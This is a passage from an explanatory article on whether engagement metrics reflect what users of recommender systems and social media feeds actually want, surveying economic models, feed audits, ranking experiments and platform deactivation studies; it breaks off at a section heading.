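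Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The exact figure depends on the model, but it implies that more than two-thirds of use has other causes, so not all engagement is compulsive. However, 31% is an average over all use. Self-control problems could account for a much larger share of the extra minutes that a system adds when it maximizes time spent.

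### Choices that disappoint

People can also choose sensibly and still be worse off, because they choose before they know what an item is like. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines "tolerance" as continuing with something after realizing that it isn't interesting. Its surveys of 6,644 and 3,864 people found that tolerance was a recurring source of wasted time and frustration.

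In A/B tests on a video platform with millions of users, next-day retention rose by up to 0.67% when the system treated signs of tolerance, such as shallow viewing, differently from signs of interest. The gain suggests that the platform had been overestimating how much users liked videos they only tolerated, though retention doesn't directly measure whether users were better off.

A disappointing recommendation matters more when the user has to cross town for it. Uğurel and Yabe describe a user who sits in traffic to reach a highly rated restaurant and leaves wishing they had gone to a nearby café. They propose that a system should recommend an outing only if the probability that it will be worth the trip is above a set threshold. Otherwise, the system should suggest something safer or make no recommendation.

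### Users with niche tastes

Engagement can mislead even if users always pick the best option available. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) shows this with a model in which a platform offers two items on each visit and the user picks one or neither.

Popular items have the same base value for everyone, which is 1 in their main example. Niche items divide users. A share *f* of users are fans, who value niche items at (1 − *f*)/*f*, while everyone else values them at −1. The average is therefore zero, the same as the base value of picking nothing. Chance adds some variation to the value of each option on each visit. For two items with base values *V₁* and *V₂*,

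P(user picks an item) = (e^*V₁* + e^*V₂*) / (1 + e^*V₁* + e^*V₂*)

E[benefit] = ln(1 + e^*V₁* + e^*V₂*)

If a tenth of users are fans, each fan values niche items at 9, which leads to these results:

| Items shown | User | Chance of picking an item | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two popular | Anyone | 84.5% | 1.86 |
| One popular, one niche | Not a fan | 75.5% | 1.41 |
| Two niche | Fan | 99.99% | 9.69 |

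Showing fans what they love multiplies their benefit by more than five but raises their chance of picking an item by only about 15 percentage points. An engagement metric counts each pick as 1, whether the user finds the item pleasant or wonderful.

The platform can find fans of niche items only by showing those items to everyone, which reduces engagement among the other users. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by never showing niche items. The fans' clicks then look like everyone else's, so the log doesn't show that they would prefer niche items.

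Their remedy is to start by showing one popular item and one niche item. After each visit, the system updates its estimate of how likely the user is to be a fan. If the estimate falls below its starting value, the system switches to popular items only. When fans are very rare, passing over the niche item once triggers the switch. People who aren't fans pick the niche item on only about 9% of these visits, so most of them see just one mixed pair.

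The more weight the discount factor γ gives to later visits, the less the remedy costs the platform. Compared with the policy that maximizes engagement, it has these effects when fans are very rare:

| Discount factor γ | Change in engagement | Change in users' benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

When γ is 0.999, a platform that maximizes engagement down to the last hundredth of a percent provides about a third less benefit than it could.

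The size of this loss depends heavily on how much fans value niche items. In the model, fans value them more when fans are rarer, so if only 1% of users are fans, they value niche items at 99. If a tenth of users were fans and valued niche items at 3, identifying all of them with no downside would raise the average benefit by only about 10%. Besbes and colleagues also simulated a smoother range of tastes and a platform that didn't know the distribution. When few users liked niche items and the platform gave weight to later visits, starting with a mix again greatly increased users' benefit while reducing engagement only slightly.

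*Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) reports an online experiment in which differences in taste caused a related problem with product ratings. Average ratings increased participants' earnings when they all had the same tastes. When tastes differed, the ratings left average earnings unchanged but shifted earnings towards whichever type of consumer the early ratings favoured. Personalization should help, but only if the system learns what the minority likes. Fedorova and colleagues show that simplifying the data too much can make a system lose minority tastes completely and recommend popular items to everyone.

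### Aspirations and paternalism

Critics of engagement often assume that the reflective self is the one that matters. Kleinberg and colleagues do so explicitly, treating its preferences as the user's "actual" preferences. But what people say they want may be an aspiration they never act on.

In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar and colleagues describe how one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, as the first DVD of a Netflix subscription. The researcher returned it unwatched four months later and eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight. A system that ranked films by stated preference would have kept recommending it on evenings when the researcher wasn't going to watch it. They also cite a study of customers of Quickflix, a DVD rental service, that found a difference between the films customers added to their queues and the order in which they watched them.

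Plans can also be wrong. Someone might decide on Monday to watch a documentary on Friday, then come home exhausted and put on a comedy. The comedy could be the better choice, because on Monday the person couldn't know how tired they would be.

Even if the reflective self is right, ranking by its preferences can backfire. In simulations by Anwar and colleagues, ranking by clicks was better for users than ranking by ratings when the platform's content was more enriching but less tempting than the alternatives. Click-based recommendations kept people away from those less enriching alternatives.

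Overriding people's behaviour can also be criticised as paternalistic. Anwar and colleagues suggest that if a student is putting off exam preparation, the system should recommend something less tempting, or nothing, so that the student goes back to work. But the platform would have to guess whether the student is procrastinating or has finished for the day and wants a break. It would also be deliberately making its recommendations less appealing, perhaps without telling the student.

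Anwar and colleagues reply that a platform has to decide which self to serve. They show that ranking by engagement isn't neutral, because it is also such a decision. They suggest letting users choose between the two systems at the start, and predict that users would always choose the one that helps them resist temptation. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that the reflective self makes the choice.

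Participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment set their own limits on screen time, based on how much they thought was too much. Setting a limit is a choice, so a critic of engagement can use it as evidence of what users want without trusting their words over their actions. But the choices users make in advance can conflict with those they make in the moment, and behaviour alone can't settle which should count.

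### Which premises hold for which content

The premises are most plausible when people choose deliberately and find out soon afterwards whether they chose well. This is a rough assessment for four kinds of content:

| Content | Are users choosing the item itself? | Does the choice show a preference? | Does getting it help them? | Does adding up engagement keep the right order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
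| Considered purchases | Yes | Usually | Yes, if the product is as described | Roughly, though each sale counts the same however pleased the buyer is |
| How-to videos | Yes | Usually | Yes, if the advice works | Not if watch time rewards padding |
| Music and films | Often, but some people skip things they like | Usually | Usually | Not for people with niche tastes |
| Endless short videos | Only partly | Often not | Uncertain | Not if some videos are much more moreish than others |

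Most feeds mix several kinds of content, and total session length doesn't show which kind is causing the problem. In the two-selves model, a feed's moreishness is the average of its sources' moreishness. If half the items are tutorials with a moreishness of 0.1 and half are clips with a moreishness of 0.9, users will behave as if every item had a moreishness of 0.5.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to check how far to trust engagement, even if a platform has too few answers to rank content by them. The platform could ask users how much they had wanted to watch and compare their answers with how much they watched. In the model, users who want 10 items but view 15 are watching content with a moreishness of about 0.83. The platform could also check whether satisfaction rises or falls as sessions get longer. Among long sessions, satisfaction should rise with length if the content's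 span is greater than its moreishness, and fall if its span is smaller. Both checks depend on honest answers, and users who underestimate how much they want to watch would make the content look more moreish than it is.

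## What experiments on social media feeds found

Researchers outside the platforms can also compare what a feed shows with what its users say they want. In an audit, they record the posts in people's feeds and ask those people about them. In a feed experiment, they run their own A/B test to compare how people behave and feel on different feeds. Much of this research uses X, formerly Twitter, because its users can choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The chronological feed shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows, so it is a convenient baseline.

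### Rating tweets from two feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited the feeds of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each person, and at the same time collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one on Twitter. A "yes" counted as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1.

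Comparing the two feeds controls for whom people follow, since someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in both. But if the algorithm picks the angriest tweets from those accounts, it might still be giving people what they want, because they can't ask for angry tweets directly. The question about each tweet tests whether it is.

The results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. Each figure is the average for the algorithm's tweets minus the average for the chronological ones.

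| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |

If the answers were split equally between yes, indifferent and no, one SD would be about 0.82 points. The overall gain of 0.06 SD would then be the same as one tweet in 20 moving from "indifferent" to "yes", and the loss on political tweets the same as about one in seven moving down a step.

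Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed than with the chronological one. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm serves revealed preferences but not stated ones. Their evidence supports this for political tweets, but for tweets in general, users also said they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection. Since political tweets did worse on stated preference, the algorithm must have made up for them by choosing better tweets on other subjects or by changing the mix of political and other tweets.

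The algorithm made readers feel happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms keep the versions of a feed that bring people back. A feed tuned for retention can evidently contain a lot that upsets people.

The audit captured each person's feed at one moment and covered only the top ten tweets, whereas an earlier study found that people view about 30 in a session. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

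### A feed built from users' answers

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked tweets by stated preference. For each person, they took the roughly twenty tweets from both feeds and kept the ten that person had rated highest, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, less partisanship and less hostility between political camps than the algorithm's feed, and its tweets made readers happier.

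However, most of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. A Democrat, for example, would see fewer Republican tweets and fewer insults aimed at Democrats, but about as many insults aimed at Republicans. The simulated feed was no better than the algorithm's feed at improving how readers felt about their opponents.

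This result doesn't hold for every kind of group. Milli and colleagues contrast it with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues (2023), which defined groups by race or religion and found that ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group than ranking by stated preference did. People may endorse favouring their own party but, on reflection, reject a reflex to favour their own race.

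A small change to how the simulated feed broke ties avoided most of the problem. Many tweets tie because there are only three possible ratings. Suppose a user says yes to 13 of the 20 tweets, and three of those 13 attack political opponents. The feed has room for ten, so it can drop the three attacks without showing anything the user rated lower. When the researchers broke ties this way, hostile content fell sharply and users didn't see more from their own side.

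The simulation had very few tweets to choose from, and engagement-based ranking had already selected about half of them. A real platform could search thousands of posts for civil posts from the other side that users might be glad to see.

### Values that the algorithm amplifies

Epstein and colleagues found that X tends to amplify posts that conflict with users' values. To measure the mismatch, they used a language model to label the values each post expressed, then estimated which of 19 values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed. They did not ask users about individual posts.

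The researchers measured the match with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which a person ranks the 19 values with, for example, the order in which the algorithm amplifies them. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation across participants was 0.30 for posts from followed accounts and −0.15 for amplification. The algorithm gave the biggest boosts to posts expressing security, tradition and obedience to rules, and it demoted posts expressing caring and dependability.

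The match differed between parties and between types of engagement:

| Compared with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

A second study by the same team again found a negative correlation between amplification and Democrats' values (−0.20), but the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive (0.04). The result for Democrats is therefore better supported than the claim that X's algorithm works against everyone's values.

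X's heavy weight on replies could explain the difference between the parties if, as Epstein and colleagues suggest, Democrats reply to posts they object to. This fits the table, but there is little data on replies. The researchers recorded 961 labelled likes, reposts and replies from 149 people over 24 hours. If 6.8% of these were replies, as in their engagement data overall, the figures for the two parties depend on about 65 replies in total.

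Other people's behaviour may also contribute. Posts with many likes, reposts and replies across X matched participants' values less well than posts the participants had liked or reposted themselves, and matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. An algorithm that learns from everyone's engagement could therefore show Democrats posts they dislike, even if they never replied to such posts.

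Likes and reposts, which made up the great majority of engagement recorded in the study, matched users' values fairly well. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* overstates the results when it says the study found that users engage more with content they disagree with.

A mismatch between a post and someone's values also doesn't prove that they would rather not see it. A person who values caring far more than security may still want to know about a burglary on their street. Ranking by values could also have the same side effect as ranking by stated preference. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds built this way might become "value echo chambers".

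### Ten coins for the news

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared the news that Americans aged 18 to 24 pick with the news they say they want. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react to them as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed.

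Participants gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources. But when they scrolled, they engaged about equally with high-quality and low-quality sources. One participant recalled liking a post about a conspiracy theory and then getting many similar posts.

The study can't show how common this gap is. The researchers counted a gap if someone engaged with a type of low-quality news to which they had given one coin or none. Of the 38 people who got that far, 34 met this standard, but it was easy to meet because posts received an average of only 1.25 coins. The researchers wanted to interview people with a gap, so they excluded the other four, and their analysis covers 20 of the 34.

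In the interviews, each participant arranged a feed for an imaginary liberal activist, undecided 18-year-old or young conservative. These feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did. They also mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as the engagement ranking did, unlike the one-sided feed in the Twitter simulation. The difference may arise because choosing news for somebody else encourages people to think about what a person ought to read, whereas Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted for themselves.

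### Turning the algorithm off and on

Audits compare posts but can't show how a feed affects its users. In an experiment conducted with Meta during the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that this lowered engagement and substantially changed the political content people saw, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

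Gauthier and colleagues suspected that turning an algorithm off might not undo the effects of having used it. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching in each direction.

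| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Reported engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD | No significant change |
| Share of conservative accounts among those followed | +0.17 SD | No significant change |
| Well-being | No significant change | No significant change |

Ranking by engagement therefore increased engagement without making people noticeably more or less satisfied with their lives. Each comparison is with people who kept their previous feed.

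The algorithm also changed whom people followed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The chronological feeds of those who switched would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who stayed. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had found through it, which may explain why their views didn't change. Guess and colleagues' experiment only turned the algorithm off, so it would have missed an effect of this kind.

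In this experiment, the feed influenced which accounts people followed, as well as what they clicked on. That makes follows less clear as evidence of what people want, even though following an account is more deliberate than clicking on a post. The algorithm may have introduced people to accounts they would always have liked, or it may have changed their opinions so that they came to like them. Opinions and follows changed together, and the experiment can't show which changed first.

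The same finding complicates the audits by Milli and by Epstein. Both treat the accounts people follow as the users' own choice, but many users will have found some of those accounts through the algorithm, so the chronological feed may already reflect some of the algorithm's influence.

The two directions may also have differed because people on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default, and they may have been unusual in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded differences left the results much the same.

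### Three feeds on Bluesky

Switching X's algorithm on or off changes many things at once, and researchers can't see exactly what the algorithm does. William Brady and colleagues used Bluesky, which lets outsiders build their own feeds, to test three feeds on 2,000 American users over the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*.

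One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, to imitate X and Meta, and another was chronological. The third reduced the influence of a few extreme users who post a lot. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* explains that this feed reduced the prominence of accounts that engagement ranking tends to amplify, without removing controversial content or selecting for a range of political views.

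Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed showed people about 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80% more after it. After the election, users of the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

The engagement feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. One explanation is that the researchers' ranking was less effective than that of a large platform, which can learn from far more data. If so, the experiment shows that a feed can contain more outrage without being more engaging, but not what users would lose if X or Facebook gave up its highly tuned ranking. The difference in enjoyment also appeared only after the election, among left-leaning users, whose side had just lost.

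### Removing hostile posts and adding better ones

A field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2022) hid toxic posts from users. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites it as causal evidence that toxic content increases engagement. As with angry replies, users may engage with such content without liking it.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested a wider range of changes. Stray and colleagues invited other researchers to propose ranking algorithms that might reduce political hostility. They chose three of the entries and added two algorithms of their own. A browser extension then changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. Each person kept the platforms' usual rankings or got one of these five algorithms on all three:

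| Algorithm | What it changed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value |
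| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources with a range of political views |

Averaged over the five algorithms, active time fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. Diverse Approval instead reduced time on X and had no significant effect on Facebook or Reddit.

The increase in time spent on X seems inconsistent with the idea that platforms already show people whatever will keep them there longest, since any change to such a feed should have reduced that time. But X may not have been trying to maximize time. Its 2023 formula favoured actions such as replies, so a feed could score lower on that formula and still keep people on the site longer. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so some of the extra time may have been time people would otherwise have spent on X on their phones.

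Stray and colleagues found that the new feeds had no detectable effect on well-being, but users' reports of their experiences on the platforms over the previous two weeks got worse by 0.038 SD. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of this decline, with falls of 0.068 and 0.064 SD. The algorithm that moved hostile posts down caused no significant decline.

The researchers don't know why the two algorithms had this effect. Both added posts from unfamiliar accounts to people's feeds, and Challenging Stereotypes also removed political posts that users may have valued. The blog post *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* adds that the team had no chance to refine the algorithms with users first, and that news about political opponents may be depressing.

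These feeds did achieve their main aim to a small extent, narrowing the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. A feed can therefore make people slightly less hostile while making their experience slightly worse. A platform that ranked only by reported satisfaction would have rejected Add News, one of the two algorithms that significantly reduced polarization.

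### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from asking people different questions. Milli and colleagues asked about a single tweet, Stray and colleagues about the past two weeks on a platform, and Gauthier and colleagues about life as a whole. Life satisfaction depends on many things besides a feed, so even a clear improvement in the feed may barely change it. If a new feed improved someone's experience of X by 0.2 SD, and each SD of that experience added 0.1 SD to life satisfaction, life satisfaction would rise by only 0.02 SD.

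Gauthier and colleagues could not have detected such a small change. Their estimate for people who switched the algorithm on has a standard error of about 0.035 SD, so an effect would need to be around 0.07 SD to be distinguishable from chance. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was more precise, detecting a change of 0.027 SD in its index of polarization, so it would probably have detected an effect on well-being much larger than that. Neither result conflicts with the finding that people dislike many of the political posts they see.

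The studies also covered different content. In the Twitter audit, users rated the algorithm's political tweets lower than the chronological feed's, but rated its tweets slightly higher overall. If 30% of the tweets in each feed were political, the algorithm's other tweets would need ratings about 0.16 SD higher than the chronological feed's to produce that result. Engagement could then be a reasonable guide to which jokes or football clips people want, but a poor one for political posts.

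Gauthier and colleagues found that entertainment accounts supplied 52% of posts in X's algorithmic feed and 42% in its chronological feed. Most of the other studies would miss this difference because they focused on news and politics. Nobody asked participants whether they were glad of the additional entertainment.

The length of an experiment matters because people take time to adjust to a new feed. Stray and colleagues estimate, from industry experience, that this takes about three months. The Bluesky and X experiments ended sooner, and the audits covered only a moment or a day. Facebook's two-year test of its quality terms suggests that even six months may be too short to measure retention.

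Each experiment changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same. Creators therefore had no reason to write differently, and the new algorithms could only rank posts written to succeed under the old ones. The chronological feeds drew on the same posts. If years of ranking by engagement have led people to write angrier posts, those posts appear in the chronological feeds too, and comparing them with the engagement-ranked feeds will understate the algorithm's total effect.

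A platform that changed its ranking for everyone would also change what people write. Stray and colleagues expect this to make their algorithms more effective, because journalists and politicians would have a reason to be more constructive. But some creators would learn which phrases a classifier labels as compassionate, just as they learned which headlines get clicks.

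## Total engagement and the reach of the platform

The feed experiments changed what people saw once they had opened an app. A platform can also collect more engagement by getting people to open the app more often or stay longer, even if none of the posts get any better. Reach means how many people use a platform and how much, whatever they think of it. To see how much of a rise in engagement comes from reach, it helps to split the daily total into four factors:

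total engagement = users × visits per user × items shown per visit × engagement per item

With *U* users, *V* visits, *I* impressions and *A* actions, the total number of actions is *A* = *U* × (*V*/*U*) × (*I*/*V*) × (*A*/*I*). This is true by definition, because everything on the right-hand side cancels except *A*. The first three factors multiply to give the number of impressions, which measures reach. Only the fourth measures how people respond to an item on their screen.

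Here is a hypothetical platform before and after a redesign:

| Factor | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users per day | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Visits per user | 4 | 5 | +25% |
| Items shown per visit | 20 | 25 | +25% |
| Engagement per item | 0.10 | 0.08 | −20% |
| Total actions per day | 8,000 | 10,000 | +25% |

Total engagement rises by 25% even though engagement per impression falls by 20%, because impressions rise by 56%, from 80,000 to 125,000. If users respond to the first 80,000 impressions as they did before, the other 45,000 produce only 2,000 actions, or about one for every 22 impressions.

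A fall in engagement per item doesn't prove that anyone likes the feed less. Suppose the original platform gains 500 casual users, who each see 20 items a day and engage with 4% of them. The average falls from 10% to about 9.3%, although nothing has changed for the original users. To rule this out, a team has to compare the same people before and after, or run an A/B test.

### What can raise each factor

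Every factor can rise because people are more satisfied, but every factor can also rise for other reasons:

| Factor | How satisfaction could raise it | What else could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | People recommend the service to friends | Friends or local groups use nothing else |
| Visits per user | People come back for something useful | Notifications, habit, fear of missing out |
| Items shown per visit | The items are worth staying for | Autoplay, endless scrolling, failing to find the right item |
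| Engagement per item | The items suit the user better | Clickbait, quarrels, autoplayed videos that count as views |

Suppose the original platform sends everyone one more notification a day. Half of the users, 500 people, open the app, look at five items each and engage with 2% of them. That adds 50 actions to the daily total, even if all 500 wish the notification hadn't interrupted them. An extra visit can't lower the total unless it discourages later visits.

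Satisfaction can also make a factor fall, as when the viewer looking for Wimbledon highlights finds them on the first try.

### Why companies care about reach

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, describe social media as a market with users on one side and advertisers on the other. They report that social media had 5.24 billion active users worldwide in late 2025, and that a typical user spent more than two hours a day across platforms. Advertisers pay to reach those users, so a platform's revenue depends partly on how many items it shows.

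Suppose the hypothetical platform shows one advertisement for every ten items and charges $5 per thousand advertisements. The redesign raises its daily revenue by 56%, from $40 to $62.50. Advertisers might pay less if people respond less, but if the price fell by 20%, matching the fall in engagement per item, revenue would still rise by 25%, to $50.

Investors also watch the number of active users, which companies give in their quarterly reports, as Cunningham notes. It is a cruder measure than total engagement. It would stay at 1,000 throughout the redesign, and it counts someone who opens the app for ten seconds after a notification the same as someone who spends an enjoyable hour there.

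A company that judges new versions of its recommender by retention, as Meta does, will keep changes that increase reach, whether or not anyone intended that effect. None of this shows that a company trains its recommender to maximize advertising revenue.

### The argument that people would leave

A defender of reach could reply that nobody has to use a social media app. The argument runs as follows:

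1. People can stop using a platform whenever they like.
2. People who would be better off without it stop using it.
3. The people who remain are therefore better off with the platform than without it.
4. A platform with more users therefore benefits more people.

The second step is the weakest. It can fail because of poor self-control, as the *Digital Addiction* experiment suggests, or because people misjudge how the platform affects them. The third step has a less obvious gap, because "without it" could mean that one person leaves while everyone else stays, or that nobody has the platform. Researchers have tested both steps by paying people to quit.

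### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

The largest such study is *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). Meta researchers and outside academics ran it together before the 2020 US presidential election, and the academics had the final say over the analysis. Its main sample was 35,442 people who used Facebook or Instagram for at least 15 minutes a day.

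The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The rest got $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because both groups deactivated at first, the comparison measures the effect of five more weeks away. At the end, participants said how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the researchers combined the answers into one index.

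| Result of staying off the platform | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| People in the main sample | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Change in emotional state | +0.060 SD | +0.041 SD |
| *p*-value for this result alone | Below 0.001 | 0.016 |
| Value after adjusting for the study's other outcomes | 0.002 | 0.14 |
| Time on the platform's app | −37 minutes a day | −20 minutes a day |
| Time on all phone apps | −9 minutes a day | No significant change |

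The Instagram result is not significant at the usual 0.05 level after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested, because a study that tests many outcomes can find some effects by chance. Some people in the deactivation groups logged back in. The estimates correct for this, so they describe the effect of staying off completely.

Both effects are small. Leaving Facebook would move the median user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. The average psychological intervention in a review of 419 trials improved well-being by 0.27 SD, more than four times the effect of leaving Facebook. Young women may gain more from leaving Instagram. Emotional state improved by 0.111 SD among women aged 18 to 24, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs confirmation.

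On average, daily users of these platforms felt slightly better without them. This counts against the second step of the argument, at least if "better off" means feeling better. But people also use Facebook to sell furniture or keep up with relatives, and they could reasonably accept a slightly worse mood in exchange for those uses.

The estimated benefit of leaving may also be too high because of who took part. Participants had to be willing to quit for $25 a week, which excluded people who valued the platforms most. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited took part. The researchers adjusted for differences they could measure, such as political party and platform use, but people who accept an offer to quit may differ in other ways.

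People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, so the study compares Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube rather than with time away from the phone. If those apps use similar rewards and have similar effects, the measured difference will be small even if all of them, including Instagram, make people feel worse. People who left Facebook spent about a quarter of the time they saved away from their phones.

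### Paying everyone to leave at once

In that study, participants' friends mostly stayed on the platform, so someone who left could miss conversations that would have happened elsewhere if nobody used it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) distinguished between leaving alone and everyone leaving, in an experiment with more than 1,000 US college students in the summer of 2023.

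They first asked how much money each student would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, they used a method in which the experimenter draws an offer at random, and the student quits and receives the offer if it is at least as high as their stated minimum. A student who would quit for $50 but asks for $70 would miss out on an offer of $60. If the same student asks for $30, they might have to quit for $40.

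The researchers then asked the same question again, supposing that they had already asked all other participating students at the university to quit for money. Finally, they asked how much students would pay, or need to receive, to have all participants quit together, including themselves. Here are the average answers from current users:

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student quits alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
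| The student quits after the others have been asked to | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| Everyone taking part quits together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The first row supports the case for reach. About 92% of TikTok users and 86% of Instagram users wanted to be paid to quit alone, so most users prefer having the app to being the one person without it. But 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay to have everyone quit. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product they would prefer didn't exist.

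Their model explains how both answers can be rational. Let *u*(1) be the value of using the app when others use it and *u*(0) the value of not using it when others do. Both values are relative to a campus where nobody uses it, which counts as zero. Then

payment needed to quit alone = *u*(1) − *u*(0)

For TikTok, *u*(1) averages −$24 and the payment is $55, so *u*(0) is −$24 − $55 = −$79. An average user loses $24 by being on TikTok with everyone else, but would lose $79 by being left out. Each student is therefore better off staying, although on average they would be better off if everyone left. For Instagram, *u*(1) is −$6 and *u*(0) is −$53.

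Standard estimates of consumer surplus assume that *u*(0) is zero, so they count only the $55 and would show TikTok as a benefit to these students.

The second row of the results shows that students still wanted $39 to quit TikTok once their friends had gone. This is harder to explain, because they should have needed very little if TikTok were valuable only because friends use it. They may have expected many of the others to refuse the offer, or wanted to keep watching strangers' videos. Bursztyn and colleagues also suggest that some people enjoy having something that others don't.

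One objection is that students may have paid to punish technology companies, or because they dislike seeing other people on their phones. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps. Students still placed a large positive value on these when everyone would lose them together, so the method doesn't make every app look like a trap. But people have less reason to resent a map app's owner or its other users, so the comparison doesn't fully rule out the objection.

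Students may also have doubted that the mass deactivation would happen, since it required two-thirds of the students at their university to sign up. For Instagram, they put the chance at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely were more negative about the platform, so such doubts probably don't explain the result.

The size of the trap is uncertain. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked directly, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the app. This reverses the order found when students put money on their answers, where TikTok looked worse than Instagram. A month without an app on one campus also differs from a world without it. The participants were all students, and only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study.

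Bursztyn and colleagues found that among users who wished everyone would quit, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. Among students who didn't use TikTok, 83% would pay to have it deactivated on campus, as would 56% of those who didn't use Instagram. Engagement data can't include these non-users, because they never open the app.

An A/B test also can't show whether a group would be happier if nobody used the app, because it changes the feed for some users while their friends stay on the platform. It can show whether the change makes a person more likely to return. Suppose a new notification tells people what their friends posted while they were away. Retention might rise because the notification is useful or because it makes being away feel worse. In the model, a company can gain users either by raising *u*(1) or by lowering *u*(0).

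Leaving together might not free people from social media. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a challenge in which groups of peers cut their TikTok and Instagram use together. Participants moved more of their time to other social apps than people in earlier experiments who quit alone. If a whole group moves to another app, its members may become trapped there too.

A user's decision to leave a platform is better evidence of its value to them than a decision to stay. Someone who quits TikTok while all their friends are on it probably gets little from it, but someone who stays may love it or may only fear being left out. Reach is a better guide to value for a service like maps, where one person's use has little effect on non-users.

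### The Los Angeles verdict

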